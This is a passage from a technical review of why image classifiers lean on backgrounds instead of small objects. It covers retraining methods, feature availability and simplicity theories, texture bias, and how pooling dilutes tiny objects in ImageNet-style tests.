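Fine-tuning with no special treatment of the hard pictures raised accuracy on them by 41 points. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, added 2.2 points on the hard pictures and lost 2.4 on the easy ones. It worked best on a network fine-tuned for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). Fine-tuning for longer improved the network itself but made DFR worse.

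Just Train Twice did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, designed it for cases where nobody has marked which training pictures break the spurious pattern. It trains a network briefly in the ordinary way and collects the error set E, the training pictures that this network gets wrong. Then it trains a second network, counting each of those pictures λ times:

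minimize over θ: λ · Σ loss(x, y; θ) over E + Σ loss(x, y; θ) over the rest.

A briefly trained network should learn the easy cue first, so the images it misclassifies (the error set) should be mostly those where the cue fails. This works well on Waterbirds, where the error set contains 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images make up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

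The method still needs a small validation set with the combinations marked, to choose λ and the length of the first training run. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst combination in Waterbirds was only 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. They also point out that λ = 1 is ordinary training, so with a large enough validation set the method should do at least as well. Its 11-point deficit on the hard pictures therefore looks more like a problem with the settings than a limit of the method.

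The error set may also be less useful here. Even on Waterbirds, about half of it is waterbirds on water, where the background fits the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are in the set because waterbirds are the rarer class. With 1,000 classes, an even larger share of the errors may have little to do with backgrounds, such as confusions between similar dog breeds.

### Fine-tuning on all sizes equally

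The best results came from changing the training set instead of the method. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations. The table gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Object's side | Center, own background | Corner, own | Center, other class | Corner, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 45.79 → 62.25 | 36.74 → 60.80 | 11.83 → 54.56 | 6.78 → 54.45 |
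| 84 | 62.19 → 73.35 | 56.80 → 72.60 | 23.37 → 69.76 | 24.19 → 69.96 |
| 112 | 72.43 → 77.19 | 70.22 → 77.13 | 55.85 → 75.34 | 55.62 → 75.48 |

The drop in accuracy from changing the background shrank from 34 points to 8 for the smallest objects in the center, and from 17 to 2 for the largest. Position hardly mattered any more. Accuracy averaged 62% on the hard combinations, compared with 60% for DFR, and did not fall on the easy ones.

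These figures suggest that lost detail can explain only part of the original failure. Fine-tuning changes neither the pixels in a 56-pixel square nor the network's design. Yet the fine-tuned network names the object on a mismatched background 55% of the time, compared with 12% for the original, so the original network was not using information that was in the picture. Singh and Davis's experiment with blurred images supported a similar conclusion. Size still has some effect, since accuracy for objects on their own backgrounds is 15 points lower at the smallest size than at the largest.

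As a control, Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a network only on the easy combinations. It did worst of the three versions on the hard ones, which shows that training with pasted squares is not enough by itself. For example, the original network classified a 56-pixel stick insect in an outdoor scene as a whiptail, a kind of lizard, and the network trained on easy pictures classified it as a partridge. Many training photographs of whiptails and partridges have similar surroundings. The network trained on all combinations classified the insect correctly.

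The control omits both small objects and mismatched backgrounds, so it cannot show which one the network needed in its training data. Fine-tuning one network on small objects against their usual backgrounds and another on large objects against mismatched backgrounds would separate the two effects.

It is also uncertain how well the skill would carry over to real photographs. Every training object sits in a sharp-edged square, in one of a few places and at one of three sizes before cropping. A network could learn to find the square and classify its contents, which would not help it recognize a hockey puck on real ice. The first fine-tuning set had only ten pictures per class of each hard combination, yet it produced nine tenths of the balanced set's gain on the hard pictures. A general trick like this, shared across 1,000 classes, explains that more easily than the network learning each class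 afresh at small sizes. The preprint reports no accuracy on ordinary photographs after fine-tuning, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

The fixed pairing of classes gives the network another shortcut. Suppose goldfish are always placed on sea lion scenes. In the balanced training set, a sea lion scene appears equally often with a sea lion and with a goldfish. Recognizing the scene narrows 1,000 labels to about two, and the network only has to decide which of the two animals is in the square. If the test pictures keep the training pairings, a network could rely heavily on the background and still lose little accuracy when the background changes.

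A network trained by Nauen and colleagues could not have used this shortcut, because their method draws a new background from any class each time. Their ResNet-50 improved much less on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. Its accuracy on the smallest objects, placed in the center on another class's background, rose from 23.0% to 27.4%, and the loss from changing the background shrank only from 25.6 points to 24.9. The eight transformers gained between 2.4 and 12.4 points on the same pictures. The transformer ViT-L had the largest gain in the whole test, from 32.5% to 60.3% on 112-pixel objects in the corner with mismatched backgrounds.

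The two training methods also differ in the objects they use. Nauen and colleagues paste traced objects instead of squares and keep sizes close to those in the original photographs, so their networks trained less on very small objects. Their result shows that mixing up the backgrounds is not enough for a ResNet-50, but not whether Fatima and colleagues' much larger gain came from training on small objects or from the quirks of their pictures.

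### How sound the pasted pictures are

A square crop pasted onto a new scene includes some of the object's original background. A drake's box has water at the corners, and a thin object's box is mostly background. This leftover background still provides a correct cue in a mismatched scene, so the measured drop in performance may be too small. But the crop's edges also stand out more against a new scene than against the original, and any errors they cause would make the measured drop too large.

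Fatima and colleagues made another version with objects traced by Segment Anything, which removes the strip. ResNet-50's accuracy in the center fell to 29%, 45% and 55%, from the smallest objects to the largest, on the object's own background, and to 7%, 19% and 31% on another class's. They attribute the drop to poor outlines of small, thin things such as insects. This is plausible, because accuracy for the largest objects fell by 17 points even where the original scene was still present. Nauen and colleagues found in a training experiment that outlines drawn too tight lowered accuracy quickly, while loose ones did little harm. The largest objects lost 25 points on mismatched backgrounds, and the additional 7 or so may be due to removing the strip. Small objects still depended most on the background, as the network kept 23%, 42% and 57% of its accuracy when the background changed.

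The filled-in backgrounds also keep cues to their original class, and objects without a bounding box are never painted out, as Fatima and colleagues acknowledge. A goldfish left in its original background helps the network label a pasted goldfish correctly, while a sea lion left in a mismatched background pulls the network toward the wrong label. Both effects exaggerate the loss of accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, and they may also exaggerate the influence of object size, because a small pasted square covers less of whatever was left behind.

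When the original object was large, LaMa generated much of the background. Nauen and colleagues discard backgrounds that are at least 80% filled in, about a tenth of the total, because they look artificial. When a photograph has several masks, they also run six classifiers on the resulting backgrounds and favour the mask whose background is least likely to receive the original label. Applying both checks to Hard-Spurious-ImageNet would make its results easier to trust.

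Shrinking an object to 56 pixels removes detail as well as reducing its share of the picture. At any one size, the object has the same detail on both backgrounds, so lost detail alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy when the background changes. It could explain why the drop is proportionally larger for small objects, since a blurred goldfish gives the classifier less evidence to outweigh a sea lion's background than a sharp one does. Objects that were already small in the original images could be used to test this. A ping-pong ball whose original box was 40 pixels wide has to be enlarged for all three versions, so all three contain the same detail. Scoring only such objects would show whether size still matters when detail does not change.

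The dataset has no neutral backgrounds. Herranz and colleagues found that objects became harder to recognize as they shrank even on blank backgrounds, and testing each object at the same size on gray would have shown how much of the decline here is due to size alone. It would also help to count how often the wrong answer matches the background. If a network labels a small goldfish a sea lion, the background probably caused the error, whereas "zucchini" might only mean that the network failed to recognize the goldfish. This count would be easy because each label is paired with one background class, but the preprint gives only examples.

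Unlike the correlations between classes, the comparison still supports a causal claim. With the object, its size and its position held fixed, these classifiers make more errors when the background is mismatched. Shrinking the object increases the fraction of their accuracy that they lose when the background changes. This held for boxes and outlines, for convolutional networks and transformers, and in two laboratories. It is not yet known whether the effect of size comes from missing detail, the object's smaller share of the final average, or the extra visible scenery.

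The claim is about objects that are small when the network is tested. It does not imply that networks learn to rely on snow for skis or players for hockey pucks because those objects were small in the training photographs. Fine-tuning comes closer to testing that explanation because it changes the training data, but here it changed object sizes and backgrounds together. A direct test would train networks from scratch on the same objects and scenes, varying only the objects' size between training sets.

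## Why networks prefer a larger feature to a more reliable one

The size of a feature is easier to vary during training with drawings than with photographs, because the experimenter decides how large each drawn feature is and how well it predicts the label. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, drew ten simple features on a black background, consisting of three shapes, three textures, and four circles that differed only in colour. Each class was a pair of features that always appeared together, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, so a ResNet-18 could learn the class from either one.

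After training, Wolff and Wolff showed the network pictures that combined features from two different classes, so it had to choose between them. A feature's preference score is the number of times the network predicted the feature's class, divided by the number of times the feature appeared. Averaged over nine sets of classes and five training runs, the score rose with the number of pixels the feature covered. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. With pixel counts matched, the network showed no preference among colour, shape and texture.

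Three kinds of "noise" lowered a feature's score even when its size stayed the same: variation in its hue, resemblance to another class's feature, and absence from some of its own class's pictures. Wolff and Wolff summarize their results as "signal minus noise". This is a rule of thumb, since it doesn't specify how many extra pixels would make up for a feature's absence from a tenth of the pictures.

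### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, examined that trade-off. They call the reliability of a feature its predictivity: how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A shortcut is more available than the core feature but less predictive. (In their artificial tasks, "core" simply means the more predictive of two features.)

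Each example starts with two numbers, z(s) for the shortcut and z(c) for the core feature. If the class is y = +1 or −1, feature i follows a normal distribution with mean y · μ(i) and standard deviation 1. Its sign then matches the class with probability

ρ(i) = Φ(μ(i)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of 0 gives a predictivity of 0.5, which is chance, and a mean of 1.28 gives 0.9. Hermann and colleagues spread each number over an input of 100 values and multiplied it by an amplification α(i). Amplification makes a feature stronger in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. They could also pass a feature through several non-linear steps first, which made it harder to recover. They call this nesting.

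Since even an ideal classifier may use a shortcut, Hermann and colleagues measured how far a network departs from the ideal. They tested it on a 30 × 30 grid of feature values and calculated

reliance = |mean of ŷ · sign z(s)| − |mean of ŷ · sign z(c)|,

where ŷ is the network's answer, +1 or −1. Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. This goes some way towards meeting the objection of Janouskova and colleagues that using context is not always a mistake, since only the excess counts. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and the correlation used in most of the experiments, for example, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about 40% of the core feature's weight.

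The networks relied on an amplified shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with a non-linear step between layers, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When two features were equally amplified, the networks relied more on a lightly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

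### A circle and a square

Hermann and colleagues then encoded the two numbers in images. Each 224 × 224 image shows a non-overlapping circle and square at random positions. The circle's colour encodes the shortcut, and the square's colour encodes the core feature. The square covers 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and the circle covers between 400 and 2,000 pixels.

When the circle's colour and the square's colour each predicted the label 90% of the time, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 increased with the size of the circle. When the circle had four times the square's area, the bias persisted even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

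A patch of plain colour loses no fine detail when it shrinks, and both cues are colours, so neither blur nor a preference for one kind of feature can explain the result. Photographs rarely allow this much control. Even when Fatima and colleagues pasted the same object at three sizes, the smaller versions had less detail. In the colour experiment, the cues also had these sizes during training, so the result shows that a feature's size can affect what a network learns to use.

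A positive bias means that the network used the circle more than the optimal classifier would, but the network may still have used the square more than the circle. The experiment also covers only a narrow range of sizes. The circle was at most five times as large as the square, whereas the ice in a hockey photograph may cover a hundred times the area of the puck.

### Why ReLU matters in the theory

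Hermann and colleagues also derived a bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, training changes each weight only slightly. The output for a new input then depends on how similar that input is to the training inputs, and the kernel is the function that measures this similarity. For a two-layer network without a non-linear step, the kernel is the ordinary dot product of the two inputs. With ReLU it is

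k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ · ‖x′‖ · h(u), with h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. To make the calculation manageable, they replaced h(u) with 0.265(1 + u)².

They then calculated how sensitive the network's predictions are to a small change in each feature's amplification. In the linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal, so a stronger feature gets no special treatment. In the ReLU network they differ, and the bias favours the more available feature when

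(α(s)²μ(s)² − α(c)²μ(c)²) · (α(s) − α(c)) > 0.

If the shortcut has the larger amplification, this reduces to α(s)μ(s) > α(c)μ(c). When two features are equally predictive, the network always prefers the more available one. A less predictive shortcut needs enough extra amplification to make up for its smaller mean. With predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.7 for the shortcut, the means are 1.28 and 0.52, so the network prefers the shortcut when the shortcut's amplification is more than about 2.4 times the core feature's (1.28/0.52). The table gives the threshold for other shortcuts.

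| Predictivity of the shortcut (core 0.9) | Mean μ(s) | Amplification needed, relative to the core | Square of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 25.6 |

The last column matters because amplification may grow more slowly than area. If a plain patch covers N times as many pixels, the length of its input vector grows only by a factor of √N. If amplification is measured by that length, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.7 needs about six times the core feature's area, which is roughly the ratio of background to object area in Hard ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues instead treat a circle with five times the pixels as having an amplification of 5. By that measure, a background with 2.4 times the object's area would be enough. Global average pooling gives some support for their measure, because a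 feature's contribution to the average grows with its area. But the theory doesn't include pooling, so it cannot settle which measure is right.

The threshold is an illustration more than a prediction, because the derivation assumes that each class varies very little around its mean. At a predictivity of 0.7, however, the two classes overlap heavily, with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1. The derivation also covers only two-layer, fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole input. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but suggests that it is tiny for small changes in amplification. The experiments are better evidence that the bias can be large.

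Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-variance assumption "somewhat risky" and drop it. They find that linear networks can favour shortcuts too, if most training pictures contain the shortcut. In a simple case, where the centers of the groups of pictures are perpendicular and one unit long, a group that makes up a fraction π of the data gets the weight

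w = π / (σ² + π),

where σ² is the variance within groups. Suppose one group with the shortcut makes up 45% of the pictures and one without it makes up 5%. With a variance of 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly equal. This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues' result for linear networks, because the cause here is how many pictures contain the shortcut, not how strong it is in each one. It does mean that removing the non-linear step would not remove every shortcut.

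Lim and colleagues also measured how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, labels based on the shortcut aligned more closely than the true labels. But they had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so some of the alignment was due to that choice. In a more controlled test, they added a patch to the corner of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The alignment rose with the patch's size, but this test used a two-layer network that was not convolutional.

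Other results suggest that the theory only partly applies to convolutional networks. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024), Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli placed two classes on concentric circles within a plane and added noise in all other directions. Fully connected networks learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented, but a ResNet-18 seldom did so when the orientation was random. How available a feature is to a ResNet therefore depends on its direction in the input as well as its strength. Hermann and colleagues' kernels do not account for this effect of direction because they depend only on lengths and angles.

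A fixed kernel also does not capture changes during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they relied mainly on colour, the shortcut, at first and on the digit's shape only later. Adding noise to the images strengthened the shortcut bias, while smaller batches weakened it. The length and method of training can therefore affect which feature a network relies on, even when the features stay the same size.

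### Larger birds and barer backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also tested more realistic pictures, from Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, varied the background's, and trained ResNet-18 from scratch. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting pictures, such as a waterbird on land, fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's would. In CelebA, a smile had a similar effect on networks trained to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive.

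They then made the background less available in several ways while controlling its predictivity:

- They enlarged the bird, which also hid more of the scene.
- They divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid with the bird in the middle and removed between one and eight of the surrounding squares.
- They turned the background gray, blurred it or added noise to it.

Enlarging the bird, removing squares and removing colour all raised accuracy on conflicting pictures. Blurring the background and adding noise to it also made the networks rely more on the bird. Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, for which they trained only a new last layer. The preference can therefore arise even when the earlier layers already recognize many objects.

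The bird-size test suggests that small objects in training photographs lead a network to learn the background instead. On the same test pictures, heat maps mostly highlighted the bird for a network trained with large birds, but mostly highlighted the background for one trained with smaller birds. However, enlarging a bird also gives the network more detail to learn from. Removing squares of background is a cleaner test of area because the bird's size and detail stay the same. Neither test shows how strong the effect would be in ImageNet, since each network learned only two labels from 16 kinds of bird and at most 1,200 training pictures.

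### Do networks prefer simple features?

A rival explanation is that networks use backgrounds because they are simple rather than large. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes with it has fewer straight pieces. Colour separates white swans from most bears with a simple boundary, but fails on polar bears. Shape would separate swans from all bears, but needs a more complex boundary.

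In an image test by Shah and colleagues, each picture has a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below, in blocks of equal size. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck. Shuffling the digits at random reduced the trained networks' scores to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. In tests with artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the more complex ones could give 100%.

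Size cannot explain the image result, since the blocks are equal and a digit's strokes fill only part of its block. Wolff and Wolff repeated a more extreme test, in which the position of a single pixel beside a handwritten digit also gives the label. Networks learned to use the pixel, and removing it cut their accuracy from 100% to 13%. When they trained on digits that all looked much alike, the network used the digits instead. A network can therefore use a tiny feature instead of a larger one if the tiny feature is consistent enough and the larger one varies a lot.

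Simplicity cannot explain the circle and the square, though, because each is just a patch of colour. The two accounts are compatible, and Hermann and colleagues include both in availability, with amplification standing for size and nesting for complexity. Such a broad term is useful only where researchers change or measure availability independently of the network's choices, as in the experiments with circles and removed squares. Otherwise, "available" could describe any feature that a network overuses without explaining why. In Waterbirds, the gain from removing colour fits both explanations, while the gain from removing squares fits size better, because the remaining water is no more complex than before.

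Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the simplicity account a more exact form. They treat learning as compression: a network chooses the rule that minimizes

total cost = L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images, and D is the number of extra bits per image needed to correct the rule's predictions. A simple shortcut has a low L but a high D. The network should switch to the core feature once

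N > (L(core) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(core)).

If, for example, the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per image, the network switches to it at 20,000 images. If nearly every picture of a ski also shows snow, the saving per image is much smaller, so the network switches later. With even more data, it may switch again to a complex cue that is not part of the object but predicts the label even better. Marty and colleagues tested this with digits that carried both a misleading colour and a complicated watermark, and the networks changed features in the order the theory predicted. The formula has no separate term for size, so size could matter only by making a feature easier to learn.

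Training on more photographs did little to reduce the background gap in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. This may be evidence against the compression account, or backgrounds in ordinary photographs may be useful enough that the network would gain little by switching to the object.

Recent work on real images suggests that networks prefer simple patterns, but doesn't show that this preference is always harmful. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained to recognize textures used a few low-frequency components, which describe gradual changes across an image, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. Signal strength rather than simplicity could explain this, because low frequencies usually carry most of the contrast in a photograph. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image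 Classification Tasks*, made CLIP models more sensitive to low frequencies relative to high ones. Models with this stronger simplicity bias did better on test images that differed from their training images, but were easier to fool with deliberate alterations.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace the preference for simple functions to ReLU, which also produces the availability bias in Hermann and colleagues' theory. When they used training to find replacements, the best ones for image tasks were almost identical to ReLU or to GeLU, a smoother variant. Replacing ReLU is therefore unlikely to be an easy fix for reliance on backgrounds.

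### Do networks prefer texture?

Another explanation is that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, which would favour water, grass and leaves over the outline of an object. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised this view in 2019 with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape.

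In these pictures the texture covers the background as well as the object. Wolff and Wolff therefore tested an ordinary ResNet-50, without retraining it, on pictures with everything outside the object masked, and then on pictures with the object shrunk as well. The table gives the percentages of all pictures for which the answer matched the shape or the texture, calculated from their results. The last column gives the score usually reported, the percentage of matching answers that named the shape.

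| Pictures | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1 | 51.7 | 21.4 |
| Background masked | 44.0 | 22.3 | 66.3 |
| Masked, object at 50% size | 50.1 | 7.0 | 87.7 |
| Masked, object at 25% size | 38.0 | 4.7 | 89.1 |

Masking the background alone changed a strong preference for texture into a preference for shape. Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of shrinking by geometry, because halving an object's width leaves a quarter of its textured surface but half the length of its outline. The last row also shows a weakness of the usual score, since shape bias was highest there even though the network named fewer shapes than it did at twice the size.

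In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept about 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. With a modern training recipe, the network kept 62% after shuffling, and people kept 76%. But the shuffling removed more shape than the smoothing removed texture. They measured less than a fifth of the shape remaining after shuffling, and about half of the texture remaining after a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test. The low accuracy after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that shape matters more than texture, but the accuracy on smoothed images does show that the network can usually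 classify images with much less texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tried to make shape and texture equally easy to recognize. They used separate pictures of shapes and textures from 20 categories and recorded how high the correct label ranked. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. This agrees with Wolff and Wolff's result for drawings of matched size. But the test measures a network's preference when the cues are balanced, which they are not in a photograph of a small object. A ski, for example, has a thin outline, while the snow around it may fill most of the picture.

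## Learning to find tiny objects in large images

A network that labels skis by the snow may never have learned what a ski looks like, or it may have learned this but given the snow more weight. These two failures are hard to tell apart using ordinary photographs. *Needles in Haystacks* (Pawlowski, Bhooshan et al., 2019) studies the first failure by itself, mainly with images in which the background gives no information about the label.

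### A 3 among other digits

Their networks had to decide whether a picture of scattered handwritten digits contained a 3. Half the pictures contained exactly one 3, in a random place. The other half had an extra digit of another kind instead, so the networks could not find the answer by counting digits. Every digit stayed 28 pixels square as the canvas grew from 64 to 1,024 pixels a side, so the 3 kept all its detail while its object share fell from 19.1% to 0.075%. The number of other digits rose from 2 to 400, which kept the clutter about equally dense. At each object share, the networks trained on 11,276 pictures, each labelled with whether it contained a 3 but not where.

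A second set of pictures came from CAMELYON, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contain breast cancer. Pawlowski and colleagues cut out squares 128 to 512 pixels wide and grouped them by how much of each square was tumor, from 50–100% down to 0.1–1%. Each training set had thousands of squares but only 20 to 235 separate tumors.

With the best settings, accuracy was reasonable for digits that filled more than about 0.3% of the image and for tumors that filled more than about 1%. Below these limits, it was poor or no better than chance (50%). In a 224-pixel image, 0.3% is a square 12 pixels wide and 1% is a square 22 pixels wide. Pawlowski and colleagues estimate that the smallest objects in ImageNet fill about 1% of the image, so by this standard most of ImageNet's small objects are large enough to learn.

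The limits are not fixed, because they depend on the amount of training data. Pawlowski and colleagues tried six training sets of 1,400 to 22,552 digit pictures. More pictures helped at every share, and most at small ones, and the number needed to reach 70% or 85% accuracy rose rapidly as the share fell. (The largest set reused each handwritten 3, so it added new arrangements but no new 3s.)

A simple calculation suggests why networks need so much data when the object fills only a small share of the image. Suppose a network checks each digit separately, never misses a 3, and answers "yes" if any digit looks like a 3. The table gives its false alarm rate on images without a 3, for two levels of accuracy on single digits.

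| Object share | Digits to check | False alarms if it mistakes 1 digit in 100 for a 3 | If it mistakes 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1% | 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 4.8% | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1.2% | 26 | 23% | 2.6% |
| 0.3% | 101 | 64% | 9.6% |
| 0.075% | 401 | 98% | 33% |

The less skilled network would be right on about 68% of all pictures when the object fills 0.3% of the picture, and on 51% when it fills 0.075%. Each time the canvas doubles in width, a network has to make about a quarter as many mistakes per digit to keep its false alarms constant. This part of the difficulty comes from lookalikes, so it would be smaller for an object that has few of them, such as a hockey puck on clean ice.

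Larger networks did better on the digits, especially when the digit filled a small share of the image. Pawlowski and colleagues, who varied the number of filters from a quarter to twice the usual number, suspect that a larger network can learn more about the clutter and so ignore it better. However, the extra filters did not help when there were only about 3,000 training images. The benefit was also less clear on the tumors, probably because the training sets contained so few separate tumors.

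Pawlowski and colleagues also varied the receptive field size. On the digits, fields of 33 and 177 pixels, which can cover a whole digit, clearly beat a field of 9 pixels. On the tumors, the 9-pixel field did best. They infer that the useful evidence in the tumor images is fine texture, and that wider fields pick up more spurious features. This explanation remains a guess because there were so few tumors to learn from.

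### Networks that never fit their training pictures

When the object filled only a small share of the picture, some of the networks failed even to memorize the training pictures. After 200 passes through the 11,276 digit pictures, their accuracy on those same pictures was still close to chance, despite much adjustment of the training settings.

To test whether the networks had too little capacity, Pawlowski and colleagues replaced the digit images with random noise and kept the yes and no labels. Every network memorized the noise, but most could not memorize the same number of digit images when the target digit filled only a small share of the image. One likely reason is that any two noise images differ everywhere, whereas the digit images are all made of the same few kinds of parts. Repeated runs of the same network either all succeeded or all failed, so unlucky starting weights did not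 cause the failures.

The method used to combine the positions of the final grid made a large difference. Pawlowski and colleagues compared global average pooling with max pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the picture; a smoothed version of max pooling; and attention, which takes a weighted average with learned weights. All four were about equally accurate when the object filled a large share of the picture. When it filled a small share, max pooling was the best for digits, and it fitted the training pictures fastest and most reliably.

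Average pooling sends the same correction to every position during training. If the 3 occupies one position in a thousand, 99.9% of the correction goes to positions that contain no 3. Max pooling sends each feature's correction only to the position where that feature was strongest. At first that position may contain the wrong digit, but once the feature is strongest at the 3, all of its correction goes there.

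The published comparison of test accuracy overstates how much better networks with max pooling recognize digits they have learned, because it assigns chance accuracy to every network that never fitted its training images. For the smallest tumors, average pooling and attention did best.

### How averaging dilutes a small object

Even a network that has learned to recognize a small object can lose it in the final average. ResNet-50 averages over 49 grid cells. Suppose the object covers n of them, each giving evidence e for the right class, while each of the other cells gives evidence b for a wrong one. The right class then leads by

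(n · e − (49 − n) · b) / 49,

so it wins only if e/b is greater than (49 − n)/n. An object that fills 3 cells needs about 15 times as much evidence per cell as the background, and one that fills 12 cells needs about 3 times as much. The table applies this to the three sizes that Fatima and colleagues pasted onto misleading backgrounds.

| Object in a 224 × 224 image | Grid cells, roughly | Evidence per cell needed, relative to the background |
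|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 3 | 15.3 |
| 84 × 84 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 112 × 112 | 12 | 3.1 |

This way of splitting a class score by position is also the basis of class activation maps, the heat maps introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). According to *Wise-SrNet* (2021), averaging loses more information on larger grids, since it reduces 256 values to one on a 16 × 16 grid but only 49 on a 7 × 7 grid. Dilution, however, depends only on the share of cells the object fills, so an object that fills a quarter of them needs three times the evidence on either grid. A larger grid makes dilution worse when the picture grows and the object doesn't, as in the digit test.

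The arithmetic is simplified because it treats every cell as showing either object or background. The cells' receptive fields overlap, so the true ratio may be higher or lower.

Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) measured both dilution and overlap in *Beyond Resolution*. They rendered 3,021 computer models of objects at five camera distances against plain gray, and tested whether networks could match two views of the same object. When they averaged a transformer's features only over positions on the object, the right object came first in 79.3% of searches. Averaging over all positions lowered this to 61.7%. Using only positions on the gray background still gave 58.3%. In a transformer any position can draw on any other, so the overlap is probably smaller in a convolutional network.

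The same study helps to separate an object's share of the image from its detail, which Fatima and colleagues' pasted pictures could not do. Meivar and colleagues placed the same crop, 256 pixels on its longer side, on gray canvases of up to 1,536 pixels, so its share fell from 1 to 1/36 while its pixels stayed the same. They then compared the transformer's features for the crop alone with those for the crop on each canvas, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The similarity fell to 0.96, 0.87 and 0.77 as the canvas grew.

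Meivar and colleagues used a less direct test for convolutional networks. When the two views came from different distances, ResNet-50 failed to rank the right object first in 39.0% of searches. When both views were cropped so that the object filled the frame, it failed in only 7.8%. For ConvNeXt V2-H, a much larger network, cropping reduced the failures from 24.1% to 2.9%. They attribute the failures that remained after cropping to lost detail, and the ones that cropping eliminated to the difference in the share of the frame the object filled. ResNet-50's figures probably exaggerate the effect of share, because the 512-pixel renderings are shrunk to 224 pixels for that network, and cropping first preserves some detail that shrinking would have removed. ConvNeXt V2-H takes 512-pixel images, so its result better separates the effect of share from that of lost detail.

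Size therefore matters for reasons beyond lost detail and distracting scenery. However, the networks had trouble matching a large view to a small one but reliably matched two equally small views, so the test measures the effect of mismatched sizes rather than of small size itself. A similar mismatch can occur between a classifier's training and test photographs.

### Max pooling and attention

Under max pooling, each feature contributes its peak value, whether the object covers 3 cells or 12, so an object no longer needs 15 times the evidence per cell to match its background. But a single strong false response anywhere in the image also counts in full. *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021) points out that average pooling suits features spread evenly over an image, while max pooling suits sparse ones. When an image contains several small objects, averaging gives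 them too little weight and max pooling counts only one of them.

Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, worked out the trade-off for a feature that is either present or absent at each of P positions. If it is present with probability α, independently at each position, then

average pooling: mean α, variance α(1 − α)/P;

max pooling: probability of finding the feature somewhere, 1 − (1 − α)^P.

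Max pooling separates two classes best when the feature is rare in both but much rarer in one, as with a tiny object that has few lookalikes. If the background also occasionally produces the feature, a large enough image will nearly always contain it somewhere, and the maximum stops being informative. Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, so assuming independence is a simplification here too.

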